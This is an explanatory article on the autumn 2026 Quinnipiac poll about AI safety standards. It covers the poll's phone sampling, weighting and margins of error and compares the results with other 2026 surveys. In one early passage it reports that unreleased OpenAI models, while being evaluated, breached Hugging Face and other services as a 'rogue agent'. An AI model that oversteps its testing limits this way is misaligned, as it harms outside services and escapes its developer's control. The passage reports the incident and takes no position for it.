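# The Quinnipiac University poll of autumn 2026 on AI safety standards

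## What the poll was, when it was taken and how

The Quinnipiac University Poll, a survey organization in Hamden, Connecticut, asked 1,202 US adults about artificial intelligence in late September 2026. Eighty-six percent supported requiring companies that develop AI systems to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development; 9% opposed it. Ninety-one percent said that US guardrails for AI systems were very or somewhat important. Seventy-four percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The organization published these results on September 30 in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When respondents had to choose between safety and staying at the forefront of AI innovation, 81% chose safety and 14% chose innovation, according to International Business Times'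 *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

Quinnipiac did not specify in its release who would write the independent safety standards or check that companies meet them. The word "guardrails" is also vague. It can mean any limit or protection placed on AI systems, so one respondent may have had a federal law in mind and another a voluntary code or a technical safeguard inside the model.

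The Quinnipiac University Poll began in 1988 as a class project under Paul Falcigno, who taught marketing research at what was then Quinnipiac College. Doug Schwartz has directed it since 1994, and it began polling nationally in 2001, by its own account. The university pays for all its polls, so this one had no sponsor from the AI industry or a campaign. The university's schools of Computing & Engineering and Business collaborated on this poll, as they had on an AI poll in March 2026.

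Quinnipiac conducted the interviews from Thursday, September 24 to Sunday, September 27, with a margin of sampling error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), which drew on Bloomberg. On September 29, a day before the AI results came out, Quinnipiac University Poll published *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), which covers the midterm elections and includes only registered voters. Quinnipiac often splits one survey's questions across several releases, and the two sets of results probably come from the same round of calls.

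### The months before the interviews

In mid-July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, reported a security breach. On July 21 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that its own models had caused it. OpenAI had not yet released the models and was evaluating their hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). About a week later OpenAI disclosed that other services had suffered breaches too, Moon (2026) reported for the technology site Engadget in *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other*. Moon described a single "rogue agent", while Bloomberg described a swarm. An AI agent is a system that carries out a series of actions by itself, such as running programs or using websites.

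By September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, had promised to slow development of the most advanced models and called for stricter safeguards, Claims Journal reported. Other leaders of companies working on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, also wanted a slowdown so that government regulation could catch up. The Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that President Trump resisted because China would gain an advantage. Eight days before Quinnipiac's interviewers started calling, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported the results of a different poll and linked public opinion to "warnings from industry figures".

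Quinnipiac's respondents answered after two months of unusually bad news about AI. Quinnipiac's release opened with a reference to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", but nothing indicates that interviewers read that phrase to respondents. It is hard to tell how far the news changed opinion. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives was 55% in March and 53% in the autumn poll. Quinnipiac reported no earlier figure for the 86% support for safety standards, so its results don't show whether the Hugging Face breach raised support or support was already that high.

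Trump announced an agreement with AI companies on voluntary safety measures on September 29, two days after the last interview, so no respondent could have been reacting to it.

### From a random phone number to an interview

Quinnipiac describes its procedure most fully in the statements it attaches to individual surveys. The statements for its May survey of 1,316 adults (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) and its July survey of 963 registered voters (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) are identical except for the dates, numbers and population, so it is a fair guess that the September interviewers worked the same way.

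Quinnipiac uses random digit dialing, in which a computer generates telephone numbers at random, so the poll can reach almost every adult with a phone, including those with unlisted numbers. The sampling company Dynata draws one sample of landline numbers and one of cell phone numbers for Quinnipiac. It uses area codes to stratify both samples by Census division, which means it sets each region's share of the sample in advance. The surveys cover the contiguous United States, which leaves out Alaska and Hawaii. Most interviews now take place on cell phones. In May, 1,184 of the 1,316 interviews were on cell phones and 132, about one in ten, were on landlines.

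Interviewers then dial the numbers by hand. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *Methodology* gives the weekday calling hours as 5 to 9 p.m. in the respondent's time zone, with additional hours at weekends. If nobody answers, interviewers try at least twice more. On a landline, they ask for the adult in the household who will have the next birthday. They select by birthday because the person who picks up a shared phone is not a random member of the household, and birthdays have nothing to do with politics or technology.

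Respondents choose whether to be interviewed in English or Spanish. The interviewer reads each question as written from a screen and can record answers that were not offered. When Quinnipiac asked in September whether people worried more about humans using AI to do harm or about autonomous AI agents doing it, 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12% gave no opinion. This is why the figures for two opposing answers seldom add up to 100%. On safety standards, the two figures were 86% and 9%, and the remaining 5% took no side.

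Quinnipiac interviews adults whether or not they are registered to vote. For election questions, it reports only the answers of registered voters, or of likely voters when election day is near. The AI results cover all adults, including the many who will not vote.

It is unclear whether all the September respondents were interviewed by phone. In its privacy notice, the Quinnipiac University Poll says it may text cell phones a link to a web survey in addition to calling, but it mentions only calls in its statements for May and July. If some September respondents answered online, they read the questions instead of hearing them, and people sometimes answer differently when no interviewer is listening.

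Many other pollsters have switched from telephone polls to online panels, which are groups of people who take surveys on the web. Some panels recruit members by random sampling, and others consist of volunteers. The difference matters when comparing results from different pollsters because, without random sampling, a volunteer panel's margin of error depends on assumptions about how well the weighting works.

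### Weighting

Quinnipiac writes in its general description that everyone has an equal chance of being selected. This is only roughly true, because it is phone numbers that have an equal chance. A person with both a landline and a cell phone can appear in either sample, and so is more likely to be selected than someone with only one. Some groups also answer unknown callers more often than others, so a random set of phone numbers does not yield a random set of respondents.

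Weighting corrects an unrepresentative sample by counting some respondents more than others, so that the sample matches the population on known traits. Quinnipiac first adjusts for the kind of phone people have, using estimates from the National Health Interview Survey, a large federal survey that asks about household telephones. It then matches the adult sample to census data on region, gender, age, education and race, using a procedure it calls sample balancing. In the usual form of this procedure, a program adjusts the weights for one trait at a time. Each adjustment slightly upsets the earlier ones, so the program repeats the cycle until all the traits match at once.

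A question from the March poll, reported in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), helps to show the size of such corrections. Among adults with a four-year college degree, 19% thought they could hardly ever trust information generated by AI, compared with 32% of adults without one and 27% overall. These figures are consistent with graduates making up about 38% of the weighted sample, since 0.38 × 19 + 0.62 × 32 comes to about 27. If half the participants had been graduates, the unweighted total would have been 25.5%. (The half is invented, but graduates do tend to answer surveys more readily.) Quinnipiac would have corrected this by counting each graduate as 0.76 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.24. A fairly lopsided sample would therefore have put the total off by 1.5 points on a question where graduates and non-graduates differed by 13.

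Quinnipiac also weights to party identification and to the result of the 2024 presidential election. No census counts party identification, so Quinnipiac takes that benchmark from its own recent polls. In May the adult sample came out at 22% Republican, 26% Democratic and 39% independent, with the rest naming another party or giving no answer. This weighting keeps the party mix steady between polls, so a change in opinion about AI is less likely to come from a chance surplus of Democrats in one sample. It also means that a real shift in party loyalties takes longer to show. The benchmark for the 2024 vote is the official result, but Quinnipiac relies on respondents to remember whether and how they voted, and some misremember.

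### The margin of error

The margin of sampling error is the range within which chance in drawing the sample would place a result 95 times in 100. For a simple random sample, in which every adult has the same chance of selection and every answer counts equally, it is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n the number of interviews. The 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of the true value that takes in 95% of samples. The margin is widest when p is one half, and pollsters quote it at that point. The number of adults in the country hardly affects it: 1,202 interviews would serve about as well for Ohio as for the whole United States.

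With n = 1,202 and p = 0.5 the formula gives 2.8 points, but the stated margin is 3.5. The difference comes from weighting. Counting some people as 1.24 and others as 0.76 makes the result less stable, because it depends more heavily on fewer answers. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance of a result, compared with a simple random sample of the same size. Variance is proportional to the square of the margin, so the design effect here is (3.5 / 2.83)², or about 1.5. Dividing 1,202 by that factor gives an effective sample of about 780, which means the poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 780 people. Because the 3.5 is rounded, the effective sample could be anywhere from 760 to 810.

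The hypothetical correction for education would alone produce a design effect of about 1.06, the average of the squared weights. The rest comes from adjusting for age, race, region, phone ownership, party and past vote, each of which makes the weights vary more. The same calculation for other 2026 polls gives similar or larger values.

| Poll | Interviews | Stated margin | Margin of a simple random sample | Design effect | Effective sample |
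|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March, adults | 1,397 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 880 |
| Quinnipiac, May, adults | 1,316 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 830 |
| Quinnipiac, July, registered voters | 963 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 570 |
| Quinnipiac, September, adults | 1,202 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 780 |
| AP-NORC, September, adults | 2,140 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1,140 |

The last row is a survey by the AP-NORC Center (2026), a joint venture of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC at the University of Chicago. It ran from September 24 to 28, almost exactly the same days as Quinnipiac's poll, so people in both surveys had seen the same news. AP-NORC held 78% more interviews, but its design effect was larger, so its effective sample was about 46% larger than Quinnipiac's.

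Most of the headline results in the Quinnipiac poll are far from 50%, which makes their margins of error smaller. For a result of 86% and an effective sample of 780, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.86 × 0.14 / 780), or 2.4 percentage points. The same formula applies to the other main results.

| Result, September 2026 | Share | Margin | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails very or somewhat important | 91% | 2.0 | 89 to 93 |
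| Support independent safety standards | 86% | 2.4 | 84 to 88 |
| Safety over innovation | 81% | 2.7 | 78 to 84 |
| Little or no trust in AI company leaders | 74% | 3.1 | 71 to 77 |
| Concerned about threat to human survival | 73% | 3.1 | 70 to 76 |
| More harm than good in daily life | 53% | 3.5 | 49 to 57 |

These margins are approximate because each question has its own design effect, and 1.5 is only the value that fits the stated margin of 3.5. Weighting by party may even make results slightly more precise for questions where answers closely follow party lines.

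Only the last row is close to an important threshold. It shows that 53% expect more harm than good, but chance alone could have produced that figure from a true share just under half, so the poll does not quite establish that a majority holds this view. It does establish that more people expect harm than expect good, by 53% to 34%. The margin of error on that 19-point lead is 6.4 points, which is wider than the margin on a single share because a respondent who switches sides lowers one share and raises the other.

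The margin of error is larger for subgroups. A group that makes up a quarter of the sample has about 300 interviews and an effective size of about 195, which doubles the margin to 7 points. AP-NORC, which ran a larger survey, reports a margin of 6.6 points for the 405 respondents it classes as independents or others. A gap of five or six points between two such groups may be due to chance.

### Errors outside the margin

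The formula covers only the error that comes from random sampling. It does not account for people who never pick up or who decline to take part, and they are the large majority of those whom telephone pollsters call. Weighting corrects the resulting imbalance in age or education, but it cannot correct a difference in opinion between participants and refusers of the same age, education and party. Quinnipiac acknowledges this in general terms, with a standing note that any poll may contain "unmeasured factors".

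If supporters and opponents of independent safety standards were equally numerous in the whole population, supporters would have to be between nine and ten times as likely as opponents to take part, even after weighting, to produce a result of 86 to 9. It is hard to think of a mechanism that would do that, because most people decide whether to take part before they know what the questions are about, and in March the AI section began only at question 16. For the result on daily life, 53 to 34, a ratio of about 1.6 would be enough. That is still a big imbalance, but it could conceivably occur, for instance if people who are wary of new technology were also more likely to have time to talk in the evening.

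The questions are another source of error, which interviewing more people would not reduce. The 86% comes from a support-or-oppose question, which states one proposal and asks whether the respondent backs it. Some people tend to agree with whatever proposal they hear, which survey researchers call acquiescence. The 81% for safety comes from a forced-choice question, which makes respondents pick between stated positions, so they cannot simply agree.

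### Testing a change between two polls

Quinnipiac had polled on AI twice before, in April 2025 and March 2026, so some of the September answers have an earlier figure to stand beside. Each of the two figures carries its own sampling error, and the errors are independent, because each poll drew a fresh sample. Independent errors add as squares. The margin on the difference between two polls is therefore the square root of the sum of the two squared margins:

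√(3.5² + 3.3²) = √23.14 ≈ 4.8

When a result is near 50 percent, a change between March and September has to exceed about 4.8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Readers of polls often set this threshold too low or too high. Some treat any change larger than a single poll's margin of error as real, which here would include a shift of 4 points. Others expect the two polls' ranges not to overlap, which would require a change of 6.8 points and so dismiss some genuine changes.

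The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life fell 2 points, from 55% to 53%. This is well below the 4.8-point threshold, and Quinnipiac rightly called the share little changed. Opposition to an AI data center in the respondent's own community rose 7 points, from 65% to 72%. That rise is well above the threshold, which falls to 4.4 points because those shares are farther from 50%. The expectation of harm had earlier risen 11 points, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Even if the 2025 poll's margin of error had been as wide as the 4.1 points of July 2026, the threshold for that change would have been only 5.3 points.

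Quinnipiac publishes whole percentages, so a reported change of 5 points could be anything from just over 4 to just under 6 before rounding, and may fall on either side of the threshold. If Quinnipiac repeated twenty questions and opinion had not moved on any of them, about one would still show a change past the threshold by chance, and a headline writer would probably pick that one.

The same arithmetic applies when comparing polls from two different pollsters. For Quinnipiac and AP-NORC in the last week of September, the threshold is √(3.5² + 2.9²), or about 4.5 points. But the test assumes that both asked the same question in the same way. When one pollster asks about "independent safety standards" and another about keeping AI "under human control", a 10-point gap may come from the wording, and the formula cannot distinguish that from a difference in opinion.

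## Independent safety standards, even if development slows: 86% in favor

Eighty-six percent of adults supported "requiring companies that are developing AI systems to meet independent safety standards", even if this might slow development down, and 9% opposed it. The quoted wording comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll's release, which summarizes the question and does not reproduce the interviewers' script. Quinnipiac published only total support and opposition for this question, so the results don't show how strongly people felt. On guardrails, it separated the 74% who answered "very important" from the 17% who answered "somewhat important".

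### What the wording settles and what it leaves open

The word "requiring" makes the standards compulsory, unlike Trump's voluntary agreement with AI companies. Claims Journal reported that executives accepted third-party safety assessments and tighter internal controls under that agreement, in place of new federal rules. Such assessments could be thoroughly independent, but a company could stop taking part if it disliked the results or the expense. Quinnipiac did not ask people to choose between compulsory and voluntary standards, so voluntary ones might have satisfied some of the 86%.

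The requirement would apply to every company that develops AI systems, from OpenAI to a two-person firm with a booking chatbot. Respondents who would have exempted small firms had no way to say so. Most other pollsters ask only about the most powerful or advanced models.

The word "independent" in the question is ambiguous. It presumably means independent of the company, but it could refer to a federal agency, a professional body or an auditing firm that the company itself pays. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) found that 43% of 2,840 registered voters thought the companies developing AI should be primarily responsible for its safety, while 28% chose the government and 26% an independent third-party body. This is compatible with Quinnipiac's result, since people can hold a company responsible for safety and still want someone else to set the standards,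 as with carmakers and crash tests. But because only about a quarter put an independent body first, the 86% is weak evidence of support for a new independent regulator.

Mentioning slower development makes the question more demanding than asking about safety alone, though perhaps not by much. In the same poll, 77% wanted AI companies to slow down or stop developing powerful systems, so the prospect of slower development would hardly deter them. Even if all of them supported the standards, another 9 points must have come from the remaining 23% to reach 86%. So at least four in ten of the people who did not ask for a slowdown accepted standards that might cause one, though sampling error makes that figure rough. Gallup also found that Americans prefer to keep rules for safety and security even if development slows.

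Quinnipiac mentioned no drawback other than slower development. Standards could also raise the price of AI services, eliminate jobs at firms that cannot afford to comply, or help foreign developers catch up. The last possibility would probably have troubled many respondents, since 69% considered it important to stay ahead of China.

### Four things respondents may have had in mind

A written standard sets out what a company or its models must do, such as refuse to help anyone make a biological weapon. It is independent if someone other than the developer writes it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, according to *SB 53 FAQs*, but each developer writes its own, so these policies are not independent standards.

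In outside testing, people who do not work for the developer try out the model itself. They might build a computer network, ask the model to break into it, and record how far it gets. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, evaluates models for dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons under agreements with several large AI companies. After a test, somebody still has to decide what to do about the findings.

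An auditor examines the company rather than the model, and might check whether staff ran the safety tests they had promised, who approved the results and whether anyone overruled a warning. In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate was considering a commission to study measures such as hiring third-party auditors to verify that developers follow safety protocols. Three-quarters of the state's voters favored the regulations, according to GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026).

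Under a license to release, a company may not offer a model to the public until an authority approves it. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, confirmed in May 2026 that the White House was studying a safety review of frontier models before their release. He compared it to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of drugs, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Weekly Roundup* (2026).

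These measures would prevent different accidents. Requiring a license to release a model would not have stopped the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI's models caused it before their release. An audit of how OpenAI isolates models during testing would have been more relevant, and a written standard would have helped only if it covered unreleased models. Someone who answered Quinnipiac with that breach in mind may have wanted any of these measures, or may have wanted action without having a particular measure in mind.

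### Proposals that stand alone

Verasight, a survey company, asked about more specific requirements on June 18 and 19, 2026, and published a summary, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), on July 13. Its 1,690 respondents were adults from a panel that it recruits partly by randomly sampling addresses and phone numbers and partly through online advertising. Of all respondents, 89% supported having independent third-party evaluators review the most powerful systems before deployment (53% strongly), 89% supported having companies disclose the results of safety tests (55% strongly), and 80% supported letting the federal government block a system found to pose a risk (45% strongly).

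The first of these proposals is the closest to Quinnipiac's, and the results differ by only 3 points. But the questions differ in several ways, some of which would tend to raise support and others to lower it. Verasight described a specific procedure and limited it to the most powerful systems, while Quinnipiac left the standards vague and applied them to every developer. Verasight mentioned no drawback, such as slower development. It also offered four answers, from strong support to strong opposition, with no option for people who were unsure. Elsewhere in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), respondents could say they were not sure whether the government or AI companies should have the final say in safety disputes, and 35% did. Some of the 89% would probably have chosen such an option on independent review.

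Support-or-oppose questions can also produce a majority for a much more drastic measure. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reported that 69% in the same survey backed making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund, or 64% when the question attributed the proposal to Senator Bernie Sanders. Few of those people can have thought much about what such a transfer would involve, so some of the support for any proposal of this kind may reflect general distrust of AI companies, or a tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes. Still, independent review got 20 to 25 points more support than the stock transfer, so respondents were not simply approving everything.

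Support was 9 points lower for blocking a release than for independent review. Unlike the review question, the blocking question specified what could happen after a bad result, and it gave that power to the federal government, which some people distrust. The survey cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, got a similar result when it surveyed 750 Republican voters in May. In its *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), 81% would let the government delay a system's release and 8% would not. But the question asked people to assume that national security experts had already found a serious cybersecurity or biological threat, which made it hard to say no.

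Verasight paid for its own survey. It sells surveys to academic researchers, news organizations and large companies, so it benefits when its findings attract attention, but it has no obvious stake in how the government regulates AI. Quinnipiac's interest is similar, because a much-quoted poll is good publicity for a university. Its polling operation belongs to the university's Office of Marketing and Communications, according to the notes to its July survey (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

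### Choosing between two policies

The AI Policy Institute has a more direct interest in the answers. It says it does independent research and polling to inform policymakers, the media and the public, but it presents its results in a way that favors oversight. It called the report on its June survey *The AI Safety Majority*, and announced in *New Polling* that "Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails". It also wrote the questions. In one, 84% agreed with a statement that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should address it, but people who doubted the risk and saw no harm in Congress looking into it had no suitable answer. The institute published the full wording of every question, so readers can judge for themselves.

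AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) centers on six forced choices between required safeguards and an alternative. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, through volunteer online panels, and gives a margin of error of 4.2 points. In 2023, it checked this method by having the polling company YouGov repeat some of its questions, and the results matched closely. The last column below leaves out people who were not sure, which makes the results easier to compare with Verasight's.

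| Required safeguards | Alternative | Chose safeguards | Chose alternative | Not sure | Safeguards, among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security measures for the most advanced models | No regulation of AI systems, with users responsible for illegal activity | 78% | 8% | 14% | 91% |
| The same mandatory measures | A ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | 66% | 21% | 13% | 76% |
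| Required government review before release | Voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 14% | 75% |
| Safety standards that the government sets and checks | Safety standards that companies set and check themselves | 62% | 24% | 14% | 72% |
| Local data centers, with guardrails on their AI systems | Local data centers, with no AI-specific rules | 73% | 6% | 20% | 92% |
| Local data centers, with guardrails on their AI systems | No new local data centers | 47% | 38% | 15% | 55% |

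A forced choice is a harder test than a support-or-oppose question, where the same person can support required review, then voluntary review, then a ban, without facing the conflict between them. When two of these policies appear side by side, respondents have to choose between them. The format also leaves less room for acquiescence.

The question was an easy test of support for safeguards because "no regulation" was a weak alternative. The institute says that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) show no argument for leaving AI unregulated in that pairing, such as faster innovation or lower costs. The safeguards option was presented as a way to keep AI from being used to make bioweapons, so a result of 78% to 8% is about what one would expect.

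Voluntary review is a more serious alternative, since it resembles what the White House and the companies later agreed to in September. Respondents still preferred required review by 65% to 22%. This is the closest test of the word "requiring" in Quinnipiac's question, and it suggests that most people who back compulsory standards would not accept voluntary commitments instead. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation found a similar preference among Republican voters. Given three options, 71% chose mandatory testing, 17% voluntary testing and 12% release without testing.

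The choice between government and company standards is less useful for interpreting the word "independent". Respondents could not choose a body outside both government and industry, so the 62% may include people who would have preferred one.

Support for bans depended on the alternative offered. A ban on more powerful systems drew 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% when it was mandatory safeguards. Many of the 63% evidently wanted some control over AI and chose the only option that provided it. Support for a ban on local data centers fell less, from 57% when the alternative was unregulated data centers to 38% when it was data centers with guardrails. That makes sense, because rules for AI systems don't address objections to noise or electricity bills. The 9-point lead for data centers with guardrails is the only close result in the table. By the usual formula, the margin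 of error on that lead is nearly 8 points, before allowing for the uncertainties of a volunteer panel.

Two further questions from the survey mentioned possible drawbacks of oversight that Quinnipiac left out. After an introduction about staying ahead of foreign competitors, 69% of respondents chose safety review and 19% chose helping American companies develop AI quickly. After a warning that too much regulation could "create red tape and slow American innovation", 68% chose a formal review and 20% chose a system that relied mostly on companies to test their own models. Most respondents therefore still supported oversight when foreign competition was mentioned, although neither question asked them to accept that the United States would fall behind.

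Surprisingly, the forced choices did not produce lower support than the institute's own support-or-oppose questions. Three of those concerned testing or review before release:

- 71% supported a bill requiring safety tests, and 13% opposed it.
- 65% supported a formal safety review process, and 19% opposed it.
- 59% supported government testing for national security risks, and 23% opposed it.

Each of these questions, unlike Verasight's, included a sentence or two from critics warning of slower innovation and too much government control. That difference and the "not sure" option, which took 15% to 18% of the answers, probably explain part of the gap between 89% and these figures. The two surveys also used different panels, and one covered adults while the other covered likely voters. The whole drop from Verasight's results therefore can't be attributed to the forced-choice format. Objections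 seem to matter at least as much, whatever the form of the question.

An earlier AI Policy Institute poll for the news site Transformer also included a license to release in a forced choice. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 73% chose safeguards that included approval by a government board before deployment, while 7% chose no regulation and 20% were unsure. Support was only 5 points below the 78% for safeguards without a board in June. But the board was bundled with other safety measures, and the alternative was again the weak one, no regulation.

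### After hearing the arguments

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tested public support for a license more thoroughly in the summer of 2025. It gave 1,202 adults from volunteer online panels a briefing on AI, then a proposal, then ten arguments, alternating for and against. The proposal covered AI programs that make decisions with a large effect on people's lives, such as who gets a loan or a job. The government, or a third party it had verified, would test each new program, and any that failed could not go into general use. Experts from each side of the debate had reviewed the material. The university's program aims to show what the public thinks after hearing both sides, which gives it a reason to keep them balanced.

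Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented much fuller objections than the single clause in Quinnipiac's question. They included higher prices for consumers, lost benefits from AI, slow government and companies' ability to fix problems themselves. Between 59% and 69% of respondents found each objection convincing. The most convincing was that federal officials would gain too much power and could write their own biases into the tests. More respondents, between 77% and 84%, found each argument in favor convincing, and 79% favored the proposal while 20% opposed it. The survey did not test an objection about lost jobs.

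Some of the 79% were lukewarm. Before the final question, respondents rated the proposal from 0 to 10, with 5 labeled "just tolerable". Seventy percent gave it a 6 or more, so at least 9% of all respondents favored the proposal but considered it tolerable at best. The result also concerns a different kind of AI. Someone who wants a test for software that screens job applicants may have no view on whether a frontier model needs one, although the examples of harm in the briefing could easily lead them to the same answer.

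The timing of these surveys suggests that the Hugging Face breach did not create the support for standards, though it may have made people feel more strongly. Large majorities already wanted AI systems checked before companies put them to use. Verasight found 89% in favor of independent review a month before the breach came to light. Support for the Maryland proposal was 81% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

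## Safety or leading in innovation: 81% choose safety

In the September poll, 81% of adults said safety was more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation, 14% put innovation first, and 5% did not choose. The share choosing safety in this forced choice was almost as high as the 86% who supported independent standards when asked whether they supported or opposed them.

In the same poll, 69% considered it important to stay ahead of China in AI. This share and the 81% who chose safety over innovation add up to 150%, so at least 50% of adults must have given both answers. That is at least seven in ten of those who wanted to stay ahead of China, though sampling error makes both minimums rough by a few points. President Trump opposes slowing the construction of data centers because he thinks it would endanger the US lead over China, Claims Journal reported. Because the two groups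 overlap so much, the 69% can't simply be read as support for his position and the 81% as opposition to it.

### A ranking and a rating

The two answers are compatible because people had to rank two goals in the innovation question but only rate the importance of one in the China question. They could call that goal important and still rank safety above it.

The poll does not show, however, that people rank safety above competition with China. Quinnipiac's questions do not distinguish someone who would accept a Chinese lead in exchange for safe AI from someone who would drop every safety rule if China caught up. Both could truthfully choose safety over innovation and say it is important to stay ahead of China. Bloomberg's report on the poll, which Claims Journal carried, also called it "unclear" how respondents rank competition with China against AI safety.

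The wording further weakens the inference. Staying "at the forefront of AI innovation" could mean having the best chatbots or the newest medicines, and a country can be at the forefront without being first. Falling behind in innovation also doesn't raise the military fears that falling behind a rival government does. "Safety" is just as broad, and a person might choose it because they worry about Chinese cyberattacks.

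Comparing the 69% with the 91% who considered guardrails important does not help much either, because at least 60% of adults must have called both important, and Quinnipiac did not ask them which they would sacrifice. Jones (2026) reported a similar comparison for the news site Semafor in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*. In that poll, which the Human Artistry Campaign commissioned, more people supported guardrails than considered it important for America to lead China in technology, but this also compares two separate totals. The campaign is a coalition of creative organizations, and AI threatens the livelihoods of many of its members.

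### How much Americans want to lead

Other pollsters found the desire to lead at least as widespread as Quinnipiac did, but how strong it looks depends on the answers they offered. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, 2026. Forty-three percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too or not at all important. Quinnipiac's 69% probably combines "very" and "somewhat", as its 91% for guardrails does. If so, a good part of it may be fairly mild support. AP-NORC's results are consistent with this. Ortutay and Sanders reported that about eight in ten adults gave high importance to keeping AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half gave high importance to competing with China.

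The research organization RAND came to a more hawkish conclusion. In spring 2025 it asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10. Thirty-seven percent gave it a 10, and 72% gave it at least a 6. The same share answered 6 or higher when asked how concerned they would be if China became the world leader. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) interprets this as agreement that winning the race should be "a top national priority". The ratings show strength of feeling better than Quinnipiac's single total can. But neither question asked respondents to rank leadership against anything else, so the answers don't show how high a priority it is.

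RAND also found that, after controlling for sex, education and age, people more familiar with AI considered American leadership more important but were no more worried about a Chinese lead. RAND attributes interest in leading partly to the promise of the technology, and worry about China to wider views of that country. This is another reason to interpret Quinnipiac's innovation and China questions separately.

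The phrase "stay ahead" also implies that the United States is ahead, which few people believe. In Pew's survey, 12% thought the United States was more advanced in developing AI, 36% thought China was, 18% thought they were about equal and 33% were not sure. A respondent who thinks China already leads might answer Quinnipiac's question as though it were about catching up, or might see little point in it.

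Many people also doubt that AI will help the United States compete. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 5% of 1,330 adults interviewed in February and March 2026 expected AI to have a positive impact on US competition with China over the next ten years, while 43% expected a negative one. Another 22% expected the good and bad effects to be equal, and 30% were not sure. Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to expect a positive impact, at 4% and 5%. The question is ambiguous, because a "negative impact" on competition could mean that the United States loses ground or that the rivalry becomes more dangerous.

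### When the price is slower progress

Gallup's 2025 survey, conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works on American competitiveness in technology, included both a choice and a rating, as Quinnipiac's did. Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Nine percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing the rules, and 11% were unsure. Yet 79% also considered it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% held both views.

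The choice was fairly balanced because each option had a drawback, either slower development or fewer rules. The word "maintain" may have favored safety, since keeping existing rules sounds less drastic than adding new ones, and Gallup did not say which rules it meant. Support for the rules differed only modestly by party, with 88% of Democrats and 79% of both Republicans and independents choosing them. Among those who preferred rules, 30% trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 56% of those who preferred speed.

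Gallup's respondents also had a clearer preference for who should test AI than for who should regulate it. Seventy-two percent wanted independent experts to test systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% the company itself, with more than one answer allowed. They were almost evenly split on who should write the rules, with 54% choosing the US government and 53% choosing companies working together. So the word "independent" in Quinnipiac's safety standards probably appeals to people more as a description of who tests AI than of who writes the rules.

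*Trump and AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters from September 15 and 16, 2026, a little over a week before Quinnipiac's. Asked "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?", 76% answered safety, 12% innovation, and 11% were not sure. The "not sure" option explains why the safety figure is lower than Quinnipiac's 81%. Among people who chose either safety or innovation, 86% chose safety in this survey and 85% in Quinnipiac's. Safety led by 80% to 10% among Democrats, 77% to 10% among independents, and 73% to 18% among Republicans. Fifty-five percent of respondents thought Trump put innovation first, and 13% thought he put safety first. Among Republicans, 42% thought he put innovation first and 28% thought he put safety first.

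*Trump and AI* does not name a sponsor. The most likely one is the AI Policy Institute, whose *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) describes almost the same method. Both surveys reached likely voters through web panels, weighted them by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and adjusted for whether respondents had passed attention checks. This similarity is not proof, because another pollster could have used the same panels and weights. If the institute did pay for the survey, it had an interest in the answer, though a question this short leaves little room for slanted wording.

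### When the price is a Chinese lead

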